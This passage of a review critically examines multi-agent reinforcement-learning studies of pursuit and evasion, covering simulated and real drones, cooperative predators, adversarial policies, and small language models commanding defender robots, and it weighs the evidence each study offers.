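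Hill describes the tandem as a sturdy unit that shields a dangerous one behind it, but the program checks neither unit's health or damage. An attacker that kept using the same lane would also score highly, so 98.2% is an upper bound on shielding. Four defenders placed at random in ten lanes would all be in different lanes about half the time, yet the random defenders spread out in fewer than 1% of games. Perhaps the random defenders start bunched together, or the program applies a condition that the definition leaves out.

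Hill also suggests that the tactics form a cycle, in which flanking teaches the defenders to spread out, spreading out makes tandem attacks more effective, and tandem attacks teach the defenders to focus. In this account, the return of each threat keeps old skills from being lost. Such a cycle could keep an arms race going, but the evidence for this one is thin. Hill's curve of survival time is an illustration, not a plot of any run. The counts come from the end of training, when the attacker used both of its tactics in nearly every game, so they can't show which came first.

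Hill did not play saved policies against each other, which would test for a cycle, or train a new attacker against the final defenders, which would show how exploitable they are. Hill's agents also trained only against the latest opponent, and in other studies drones trained this way lost some of their old skills.

Hill gave the two sides the same means in every run, so the study doesn't connect the tactics to unequal strength.

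### Do weaker hunters work together?

Tsutsui, Tanaka and colleagues (2024) varied the relative strength of attackers and defenders in *Collaborative hunting in artificial agents with deep reinforcement learning*. One, two or three predators (the attackers) chased a single prey for up to 30 seconds, with 120%, 100% or 80% of the prey's acceleration. In some versions only the predator that caught the prey earned a reward, and in others all the predators did.

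A single predator that accelerated at least as fast as the prey caught it in almost every game, so a partner could add very little. A lone predator with 80% of the prey's acceleration rarely succeeded, and each extra predator raised the success rate sharply. To test whether the predators did more than hunt individually, Tsutsui and colleagues compared them with hunters who act independently. If one hunter succeeds with probability p, at least one of n independent hunters succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. With p = 0.2, two hunters would succeed in 36% of games. The slow teams did much better than this formula predicts, except for pairs with separate rewards.

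The researchers then mapped where each player spent its time over 1,000 games and compared each predator's map with the prey's. When the predators had separate rewards, both of their maps resembled the prey's, with correlations of 0.83 and 0.78. When they shared the reward, the correlations were 0.65 and 0.01. One predator followed the prey while the other kept to a different part of the field. Tsutsui and colleagues call them a chaser and a blocker, and found similar differences in their choice of actions.

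An idle predator would also leave a map unlike the prey's, but the second predator was probably helping, because the pairs that shared a reward beat the prediction for independent hunters. Three slow predators with separate rewards also beat that prediction, and all of their maps resembled the prey's, so different roles weren't the only way to do it.

Tsutsui and colleagues analysed roles only among the slow predators, reasoning that faster predators gain little from cooperating, which makes cooperation unlikely to evolve in nature. It is therefore unknown whether faster predators with a shared reward also divided the work, or whether being slower caused the slow ones to do so.

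Atif and Atif (2026), in *Does Centralized Learning Help Embodied Agents Coordinate*, compared all three speed ratios (ν = 2, 1 and 0.5) and got a result that suggests the opposite. Two predators hunted two prey on a small grid, and some agents had limited stamina. Before measuring anything, the researchers wrote down their rules for interpreting the results and their predictions, including that predators would coordinate more when they were slower than the prey.

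The researchers used seven measures because any single one can mislead. To count as coordinated, a pair of predators had to make more captures than its members' separate contributions would explain. The researchers estimated those contributions by pairing each predator with a partner that moved at random. The pair also had to catch prey together, or approach them from opposite sides, more often than random predators facing the same prey.

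On a five-by-five grid, trained predators were together at a capture more often than random ones in 20 of 24 comparisons. They were on opposite sides of the prey less often in 21. The pair beat its members' separate contributions in only two. Two predators that each chased the nearest prey would produce this pattern. Joint captures were most common at equal speed, less common when the predators were faster and least common when they were slower, the reverse of the prediction. Limited stamina also made them rarer in most cases. On an eight-by-eight grid, no pair coordinated.

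The two studies differ in ways that could explain this. In the grid game, even slow predators can catch prey alone. In one setting with faster prey, they made two captures in about 41 steps. In the 2024 study, a slow predator hunting alone usually failed. Being weaker may therefore lead to teamwork only when it makes solo hunting fail, and perhaps only when partners share the reward. Atif and Atif programmed but did not run a version in which a capture takes two predators, which would help to test this explanation.

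In most versions each predator chose its own move. When the pair instead picked the best joint move from a shared table of values, slow predators with unlimited stamina made their two captures in 23.7 steps rather than 40.8. They also approached from opposite sides more often and gained from hunting as a pair. On the larger grid the same change made captures take longer, probably because the predators had almost never tried the joint moves that their table rated best.

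### What a query is worth

A handicap can also change how a player uses information. In the game that *Strategic Communication under Threat* describes, the pursuer, again the attacker, can ask for the evader's position at any moment. Doing so reveals its own position, and the evader automatically shoots at it. At a distance r, the shot hits with probability

2^(−r / rₑ),

where rₑ is the shooting radius. The chance is one half at that distance and one quarter at twice that distance. The evader's speed ranged from a tenth of the pursuer's to four times the pursuer's, so ν ranged from 10 down to 0.25.

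In the speed sweep, reliance on communication rose with the evader's speed for two of the three learning methods and showed no trend for the third. Reliance is the pursuer's average payoff divided by its average number of queries, measured in games where queries carry no penalty except the danger. A pursuer that averages 800 points and 20 queries a game has a reliance of 40, so it would break even if each query deducted 40 points and it kept playing the same way.

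This score doesn't measure how often the pursuer queries. If the same pursuer earned its 800 points from ten queries, its score would double. The pursuers' win rates showed no trend with speed, so a rising score may mean that they queried less often against faster evaders. For the same reason, the third method's flat trend is not evidence that its pursuer failed to learn what information is worth. The researchers prove that the score is a lower bound on what a query is worth, but the proof assumes a zero-sum game in equilibrium. Their game is not zero-sum, because the evader earns nothing when its shot hits, and nobody checked whether the learned policies were close to an equilibrium.

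Turning limits make the flat win rates less surprising. Both players have the same maximum sideways acceleration, so the radius of a player's tightest turn grows with the square of its speed. An evader four times as fast as the pursuer needs a turning circle 16 times as wide, within a bounded map.

Unequal ability to predict the opponent had a much clearer effect. Some agents had an extra network that estimated where the other player was between queries. The pursuer won 47% of games when neither side had this network, 66% when only the pursuer had it and 17% when only the evader did. With this advantage, the pursuer queried on 15% of steps instead of 24% and waited about 39 steps between queries instead of 10. In this case the researchers measured the queries directly, so the change in behaviour is not in doubt.

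The pursuer also circled the spot where it expected the evader to be, and its estimate typically grew less certain just before it asked again. This timing gave a modest gain. The learned pursuer won 62% of games, compared with 57.6% for one that asked every 40 steps.

### Finding patterns in movement

Hill chose the tactics before counting them, while other researchers look for patterns in the recorded movements. In *Emergent Behaviors in Multi-Agent Target Acquisition*, Sharma, Zaroukian and colleagues (2022) trained three pursuers and one evader together, then fixed the evader's policy and replaced the pursuers with scripted ones. Some ran straight at the evader, and others headed for the point where they could intercept it. The researchers divided the arena into 25 cells and recorded how long the evader spent in each during a game.

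Each of ten standard classifiers identified the evader's opponents from these 25 numbers with more than 96% accuracy. The evader circled at about half the distance from the centre to the wall against the scripted pursuers, and much farther out against the pursuers from training. The trained pursuers touched it about 100 times per game, while three interceptors touched it fewer than two times.

Sharma and colleagues conclude that the evader's policy contains several strategies for different opponents. But the classifiers learned from games labelled by pursuer team, so the classifiers' accuracy shows only that the evader takes different paths against different teams. The evader used the same fixed network throughout, and one simple rule, such as keeping away from the nearest pursuer and the walls, could also produce wide circles against some teams and narrow ones against others.

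Clustering groups similar stretches of movement without labels, using features such as speed and turning. *Deep RL Needs Deep Behavior Analysis* (2025) does this for an agent that searches for food, then uses decision trees to find which features of the task predict a switch from one group to another. In a pursuit game, the method could reveal a manoeuvre that nobody had thought to define. However, the groups depend on which features the researchers choose, and many clustering methods return groups even when the behaviour varies smoothly. A person still has to examine and name each group.

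Mi, Li and colleagues (2026) examined the policy itself in *Unveiling Complex Collective Behaviors from Simple Rewards*. Their prey lose a point when a predator touches them and are penalised slightly for effort. They earn nothing for staying together, yet they form herds when predators are near.

Mi and colleagues estimated how much each input affected the prey's actions, then retrained the prey without certain inputs to see whether the herds disappeared. They also placed an imaginary prey, invisible to the others, at every point of the field and mapped how the policy would steer it from there, even where no prey went during the game.

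The maps showed the prey steering towards the boundaries between predators' zones, where two predators are equally far away. The same thing happened with other group sizes and speed ratios, so unequal speed doesn't seem to be the cause. A prey that always turned away from the nearest predator would also end up on such a boundary, because crossing it would make the other predator the nearest. Several prey doing this would end up close together without being drawn to one another. This can't fully explain the prey's behaviour, since prey still lined up their headings when there were no predators, although they didn't move closer together.

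### Reading intention into movement

People watching these games readily interpret the agents' moves as planned. *Agile Interception of a Flying Target using Competitive Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a study of a drone that hunts another with a net, lists feints among the evader's learned manoeuvres. A feint is meant to provoke the wrong reaction, but a recording shows only a sudden change of direction, not its purpose.

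The line-crossing game sets a stricter standard for deception, because a slow start helps only if the guard misjudges the runner's speed. A comparable test would repeat the drone's turn against a pursuer that doesn't react to it. If the turn helped just as much, it would be an ordinary dodge. Another test would hide the pursuer's position from the drone and check whether the turn still came at the right moment.

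The pursuing drones that Gavin and Bronz trained attacked one after another in quick succession rather than surrounding their target. This kept them from colliding. Gavin and Bronz offer two possible reasons why the drones did not surround the evader. The evader was easy to catch directly early in training, so the pursuers may have learned to attack that way and been slow to change. Alternatively, the evader may have had so little room that surrounding it was unnecessary. Training against a strong evader from the start would test the first explanation, and a larger arena would test the second. Gavin and Bronz tried neither, so their results are consistent with both.

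Even a real division of labour needn't involve a plan. Each of Tsutsui and colleagues' predators learned separately, treated the others as part of its surroundings and had no component for working out what a partner intended. In the networks of predators that shared a reward, internal activity was organised largely by the distances between the predators and the prey. A rule based on distances was apparently enough to produce a blocker. "Blocker" here refers only to where the predator went and how that helped, since the predator may not have expected the chaser to drive the prey towards it.

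Collisions also need careful interpretation, because a learned attacker that hits a defender may be clearing the way for its partner, as in the two-against-two game, or may just be bad at avoiding defenders. Checking whether it collides mostly in positions where a block would help the attackers could distinguish the two.

Atif and Atif found a clear case of false teamwork in their grid game. One of their seven measures was how much one predator's move reveals about its partner's move in the same situation. On the larger grid, predators that broke ties between equally rated moves by taking the first on the list scored higher on this measure than those that broke ties at random. This held in all 12 combinations of learning method and setting, yet none of the higher-scoring predators passed the test for coordination. The agents had explored so little of the grid that they had never tried most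 of the moves they rated best, and ties were common. The first move on the list was a step to the right, so both predators tended to step right.

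## Unfamiliar opponents and physical robots

Agents learn their tactics from the opponents they practise against. If a pursuer catches 90% of its training partners, it may be good, the partners may share a weakness, or they may never have tried a move that would defeat it. Testing it on new opponents can help tell these cases apart.

An even win rate is no more informative. Xiao and Feroskhan (2023), in *Learning Multi-Pursuit Evasion for Safe Targeted Navigation of Drones*, trained a runner drone (the attacker) to reach a box while two chasers of the same speed (the defenders) tried to knock the runner down. The sides learned in turn, each against the other's latest policy. Training stopped once the two success rates were within a preset margin of each other, which they treat as a sign of an approximate Nash equilibrium.

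But the value of a game need not be one half. At the two gates it was 71% for the stronger attacker, which won only half the time if it split its attacks evenly. Sánchez Roncero and colleagues later rebuilt this training method for their own drones, and the latest-opponent scheme came last in their comparison.

### Opponents trained to win

Littman looked for weaknesses more directly by training a challenger against each frozen policy. In *Adversarial Policies* (2019), Adam Gleave, Michael Dennis and colleagues showed that such a challenger may need little skill. Their victims were simulated humanoid players that another team had trained through self-play, and they gave each challenger less than 3% as much training as its victim.

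In one of their games, a runner (the attacker) tries to cross a line and a blocker (the defender) tries to stop it. The self-play blocker stopped the runner in 47% of games. The challenger, which never learned to stand up properly, stopped it in 86%. When the researchers hid the blocker's position from the runner, the runner beat the challenger in 99% of games but did worse against ordinary blockers. The runner therefore lost to the challenger so often because of how it reacted to movements it had never seen.

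Later work found the same weakness in much stronger players. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (*Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, 2022) trained a challenger that won more than 97% of its games against KataGo, a program that plays Go better than any human. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (*Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, 2024) tried three defences, and newly trained challengers beat all of them. Lu and colleagues' pursuers with limited sight also did far worse against a challenger in the graph chase.

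### Three pursuers and one evader

Gavin and Bronz played every kind of pursuer they had against every kind of evader, but did not train a challenger. In their game, three drones with nets chase one drone without a net. There is no target to defend, so the pursuers are the attackers. They catch the evader when its centre comes within a set distance of any net. All four drones are equally manoeuvrable, but the pursuers have more room because the evader is penalised during training for leaving the middle 12 by 12 by 6 metres of the 32 by 32 by 16 metre arena.

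Each pairing played 10,000 simulated games of up to ten seconds. The table gives the percentages of games that ended in a catch, an escape (the evader lasted ten seconds) and a crash by either side, in that order.

| Pursuers | Scripted evader | Evader trained against the latest pursuers | Evader from prioritised self-play |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scripted | 71.9 / 0.2 / 27.9 | 64.7 / 16.4 / 18.9 | 20.0 / 40.2 / 39.8 |
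| Trained only against the scripted evader | 65.2 / 5.7 / 29.1 | 23.0 / 11.9 / 65.1 | 3.5 / 11.9 / 84.6 |
| Trained against the latest evader | 69.3 / 9.0 / 21.7 | 50.9 / 25.4 / 23.7 | 22.5 / 45.0 / 32.5 |
| From prioritised self-play | 88.1 / 0.2 / 11.8 | 93.3 / 0.3 / 6.4 | 88.4 / 3.4 / 8.2 |

The scripted evader flies away from the pursuers and the walls. Pursuers trained only against it caught it in 65.2% of games, but they caught the strongest learned evader in only 3.5%. In 84.3% of games against the learned evader, the pursuers crashed and the evader did not. They mostly lost control or hit something when they faced turns they had not met in training, and they rarely failed by running out of time.

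The pursuers that specialised against the scripted evader had no advantage even against it. Pursuers from prioritised self-play caught it in 88.1% of games, although their pool contained only learned evaders.

Evaders showed the same pattern. An evader trained only against scripted pursuers that head for its current position outlasted them in 93.9% of games, but it outlasted pursuers trained by prioritised self-play in 0.3%.

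A catch rate also depends on how often the evader crashes. The prioritised pursuers had their lowest catch rate, 76.9%, against an evader that learned to command its velocity instead of its thrust and rotation. That evader crashed by itself in 14.3% of games. If those crashes counted as wins, the pursuers would have won about 91% of games.

The prioritised pursuers' results are good evidence that they had not just memorised the evaders they trained with. They are weaker evidence of robustness, because almost every other kind of pursuer caught evaders from the other schemes more easily than the prioritised pursuers' training partners. An evader trained against the frozen pursuers, as in Gleave's experiments, might do much better than any in the table.

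### A pursuer that misses a hovering drone

The one-on-one study, *Agile Interception of a Flying Target using Competitive Reinforcement Learning*, reports a stranger failure. A pursuer with a net, again the attacker, hunts an equally capable evader, and a catch has the same definition as before. Each side trained only against the other's latest policy. The researchers trained one pair in a large arena (40 by 40 by 14 metres) and another in a small one (8 by 8 by 5 metres), then ran 10,000 games for each pairing. The table shows the percentage of games that ended in a catch.

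| Arena | Pursuer | Hovering evader | Scripted evader that flees | Learned evader |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large | Pure pursuit | 100 | 15.9 | 24.6 |
| Large | Proportional navigation | 97.5 | 68.8 | 49.2 |
| Large | Learned | 20.7 | 34.0 | 66.5 |
| Small | Pure pursuit | 96.4 | 19.5 | 58.3 |
| Small | Proportional navigation | 97.4 | 19.6 | 37.7 |
| Small | Learned | 90.7 | 71.8 | 78.8 |

In the large arena, the learned pursuer was the best of the three against the learned evader and the worst against a hovering one, where 74% of its games ran out of time. The researchers suggest that the pursuer had probably never trained against a stationary target, because its partner always tried to escape. It has no memory, so it can't distinguish an evader that has hovered for five seconds from one that has paused before a dash. In the small arena, the walls restrict the evader's movement, so the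 pursuer there had probably practised against slow targets.

By the end of training, both drones' reward curves were nearly flat, which the researchers took as a sign that the pair was close to a Nash equilibrium. The large-arena results cast doubt on this, because the evader could have cut its chance of being caught from 66.5% to 20.7% by hovering. The evader's reward also includes its distance from the pursuer and several penalties, so catch rates alone can't rule out a near-equilibrium, but those terms would have to outweigh a very large drop in captures.

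The evasion rates in this study are not comparable with those from the three-pursuer games, because here a pursuer's crash counts as an evasion. In the large arena, the learned evader had an evasion rate of 74.6% against pure pursuit. The pursuer crashed alone in 73.5% of all games, and the evader lasted the full ten seconds in only 1.1%. Against the same evader, proportional navigation crashed alone in 27.1% of games and the learned pursuer in 17.2%. Part of the learned pursuer's advantage is therefore that it crashes less often.

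The researchers also flew the small-arena pursuer on a real drone against a virtual evader. It made seven catches in 28 seconds without crashing or leaving the arena, or one every four seconds. This is close to the simulated average of 3.8 seconds, which counts each failure as ten seconds. However, this was a single flight, and a virtual evader can't disturb the air or collide with anything.

### Forty-two flights

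Sánchez Roncero and colleagues tested learned pursuit and evasion policies on two identical small drones, without adjusting the policies after simulation. The drones started three metres apart and flew for up to 12 seconds, and the pursuer made a capture if the drones' centres came within 0.15 metres of each other. In simulation, the capture radius was 0.1 metres and the time limit was 10 seconds. They widened the radius because the real drones' propeller guards can touch before the centres are 0.1 metres apart, whereas the simulated drones can pass through each other.

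The learned policies came from prioritised self-play, equal sampling from a pool of past opponents, and training against the latest opponent.

| Pursuer | Evader | Flights | Captures | Escapes | A drone left the arena |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prioritised | Hovering | 5 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| Prioritised | Flying in a circle | 5 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| Prioritised | Scripted, flees | 5 | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| Prioritised | Steered by a person | 3 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
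| Prioritised | Prioritised | 5 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| Prioritised | Equal sampling | 5 | 2 | 0 | 3 |
| Prioritised | Latest opponent | 3 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Equal sampling | Prioritised | 3 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| Latest opponent | Prioritised | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Scripted | Prioritised | 2 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Steered by a person | Prioritised | 3 | 0 | 3 | 0 |

The prioritised pursuer made 27 captures in 31 flights. It caught the hovering, circling and prioritised evaders it had trained against in all 15 flights, and the four kinds that were new to it in 12 of 16. If familiarity made no difference, all four failures would fall among the new evaders about 6% of the time, so the results suggest but don't establish that unfamiliar evaders are harder to catch. In two of the failures the pursuer flew out of the arena, much as simulated pursuers crashed when they met unfamiliar evaders. In a third, the evader left the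 arena first.

In the simulated comparison of the three schemes, which started from nearly the same positions, the prioritised policies won at least 59% of games on average in each role. In the real flights against the other two schemes, the prioritised pursuer won six of eight, counting the one in which the evader left the arena, and the prioritised evader won three of six. Both results are compatible with the simulation. The wider capture radius favours pursuers, so it may explain some of the gap between the roles, but with so few flights the whole gap could be due to chance.

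Other starting positions made the chase harder. When the simulated drones started anywhere in the arena, the prioritised pursuer caught 43% of the learned evaders within 10 seconds and 44% within 20. Nearly all captures came in the first 10 seconds, so the extra two seconds in the real flights probably mattered little. The real flights all began from one layout, so they can't show how often the pursuer would succeed from others.

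Five captures in five flights is also weak evidence of a high success rate, because a pursuer that succeeded only 55% of the time would capture the evader in all five flights about once in 20 sets. In simulation, the prioritised pursuer was weak against the hovering evader, but on the real drones it caught that evader every time, in 2.5 seconds on average. The wider radius may have reduced the weakness, or five flights may have been too few to reveal it.

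In five recorded flights, the pursuer headed more directly towards where the evader would be 0.3 seconds later, if the evader kept its current velocity, than towards where the evader was. In simulation, hiding the evader's velocity made the pursuer slower and less successful. So the pursuer uses the evader's motion to take a shorter path, although Sánchez Roncero and colleagues note that this doesn't show that the network makes an explicit prediction.

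The games against a person are a weak test of human skill. Although the two sides had equal drones, the person could only set a velocity, while the learned policies controlled thrust and rotation directly.

### A language model gives the orders

All the drones above learned by playing. *Engagement-Aware Agentic Pursuit-Evasion* (Acharya, Goyette and colleagues, July 2026) instead uses ready-made language models with no training in the game. The attackers, who are the evaders, try to reach a region, and four defenders try to stop them. All the robots are simulated and follow the same simple rules of motion on a flat field. Each sees only a cone ahead of it, but teammates share what they see.

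One language model commands each team. Every three or five seconds it receives a written description of the positions its team can see, then gives each robot a role and a one-sentence reason for it. Ordinary control software does the steering. An attacker can advance or flee. A defender has four possible roles:

- Defend: hold a position on the edge of the region.
- Neutralise: hit a chosen attacker. One defender is enough, but it is out of the game afterwards, and the team earns one point.
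- Capture: close in on a chosen attacker without touching it. At least two defenders with this role must be within a set radius at the same time. The team earns two points and keeps its robots.
- Scout: go and look at an area that nobody has seen recently.

The defence also scores a point when an attacker leaves the field. If any attacker reaches the region, the game ends and the defence loses, whatever its score.

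Acharya and colleagues compared six models with a fixed rule that sends the defenders nearest to an attacker after it and leaves the rest on guard. The rule also makes an attacker flee when a defender comes too close. Each planner played 40 games at each of the two planning intervals. The table pools both intervals, and its third column covers all games except breakthroughs and unfinished games.

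| Planner | An attacker got through | Every attacker stopped or gone | Unfinished |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 Nano | 24% | 20% | 56% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 25% | 41% | 34% |
| Fixed rule | 29% | 44% | 28% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 35% | 30% | 35% |
| Qwen3 30B | 49% | 48% | 4% |
| DeepSeek Chat | 50% | 35% | 15% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 53% | 44% | 4% |

No model clearly beat the fixed rule. With 80 games each, a difference of four or five points could easily be due to chance. GPT-5 Nano had a low breakthrough rate, but more than half of its games were unfinished. It ranks slightly ahead if a stalemate counts as a win for the defence, as it does in most pursuit games, but last if the defence has to deal with every attacker.

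The models' breakthrough rates also depend on both commanders. A low rate can mean a good defence or a timid attack. The Gemini games suggest a timid attack, because more than one attacker per game left the field, compared with almost none for most other planners. Testing one defending model against several attacking ones, and the reverse, would separate the two explanations, much as cross-play does for learned policies.

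With Qwen as commander, the defenders made about 1.8 captures per game, the most of any planner, and never neutralised an attacker. An attacker still got through in almost half of the games, and earlier captures didn't make up for that loss. Qwen's replies failed to follow the required format 863 times. When repeated attempts fail, the software gives the team a safe default role, so some of Qwen's play may have come from the software. With Llama as commander, the defenders neutralised about one attacker per game and lost a robot each time.

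Six of the seven planners achieved more captures when they replanned less often. A capture needs two defenders to reach the same attacker together, and new orders every three seconds may split them up before they arrive. The number of breakthroughs did not change consistently.

The fixed rule is a rough benchmark, and the researchers say they didn't tune it. When four defenders are active, its stated default settings assign only one to capture, which isn't enough to make a capture. Its teams still made about one capture per game, so the experiments probably used different settings. The models are also small or old by the standards of late 2026, so these results are little evidence of what the strongest current models could do.

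In a second experiment, some of the objects approaching the region were birds or civilian drones, and three of the models had to use photographs to tell them apart from hostile drones. An attacker got through in 21% of Claude's games, 26% of Gemini's and 34% of GPT-5 Nano's. These rates aren't comparable with those in the first experiment, because harmless objects replaced some attackers. In the published examples, all three models identified the hostile drones correctly, but each mistook at least one civilian drone for a threat.

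A single commander has all of its team's observations, but the whole team depends on it. In *Consensus Within, Competition Between* (October 2026), each defender has its own language model, and the team divides up its tasks by auction. The model picks one of four ways to weight its robot's bids, such as an aggressive setting that gives less weight to losing robots, and marks each threat as low, medium or high priority. It doesn't choose the task or write the bid, which limits the damage one bad answer can do.

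Acharya and colleagues kept the defence at four robots and varied the number of attackers from one to four, but their tables combine those games, so the percentages above don't show how much each extra attacker helped. Under the rules, numbers should matter because four defenders can capture at most two attackers at once, and capturing two leaves no defender on guard. Against four attackers, the defenders must either capture them in turn or start sacrificing robots. In two example games from the second experiment, with no harmless objects, the defenders neutralised both attackers when they faced two, but when they faced four, one got through before they could deal with the rest.
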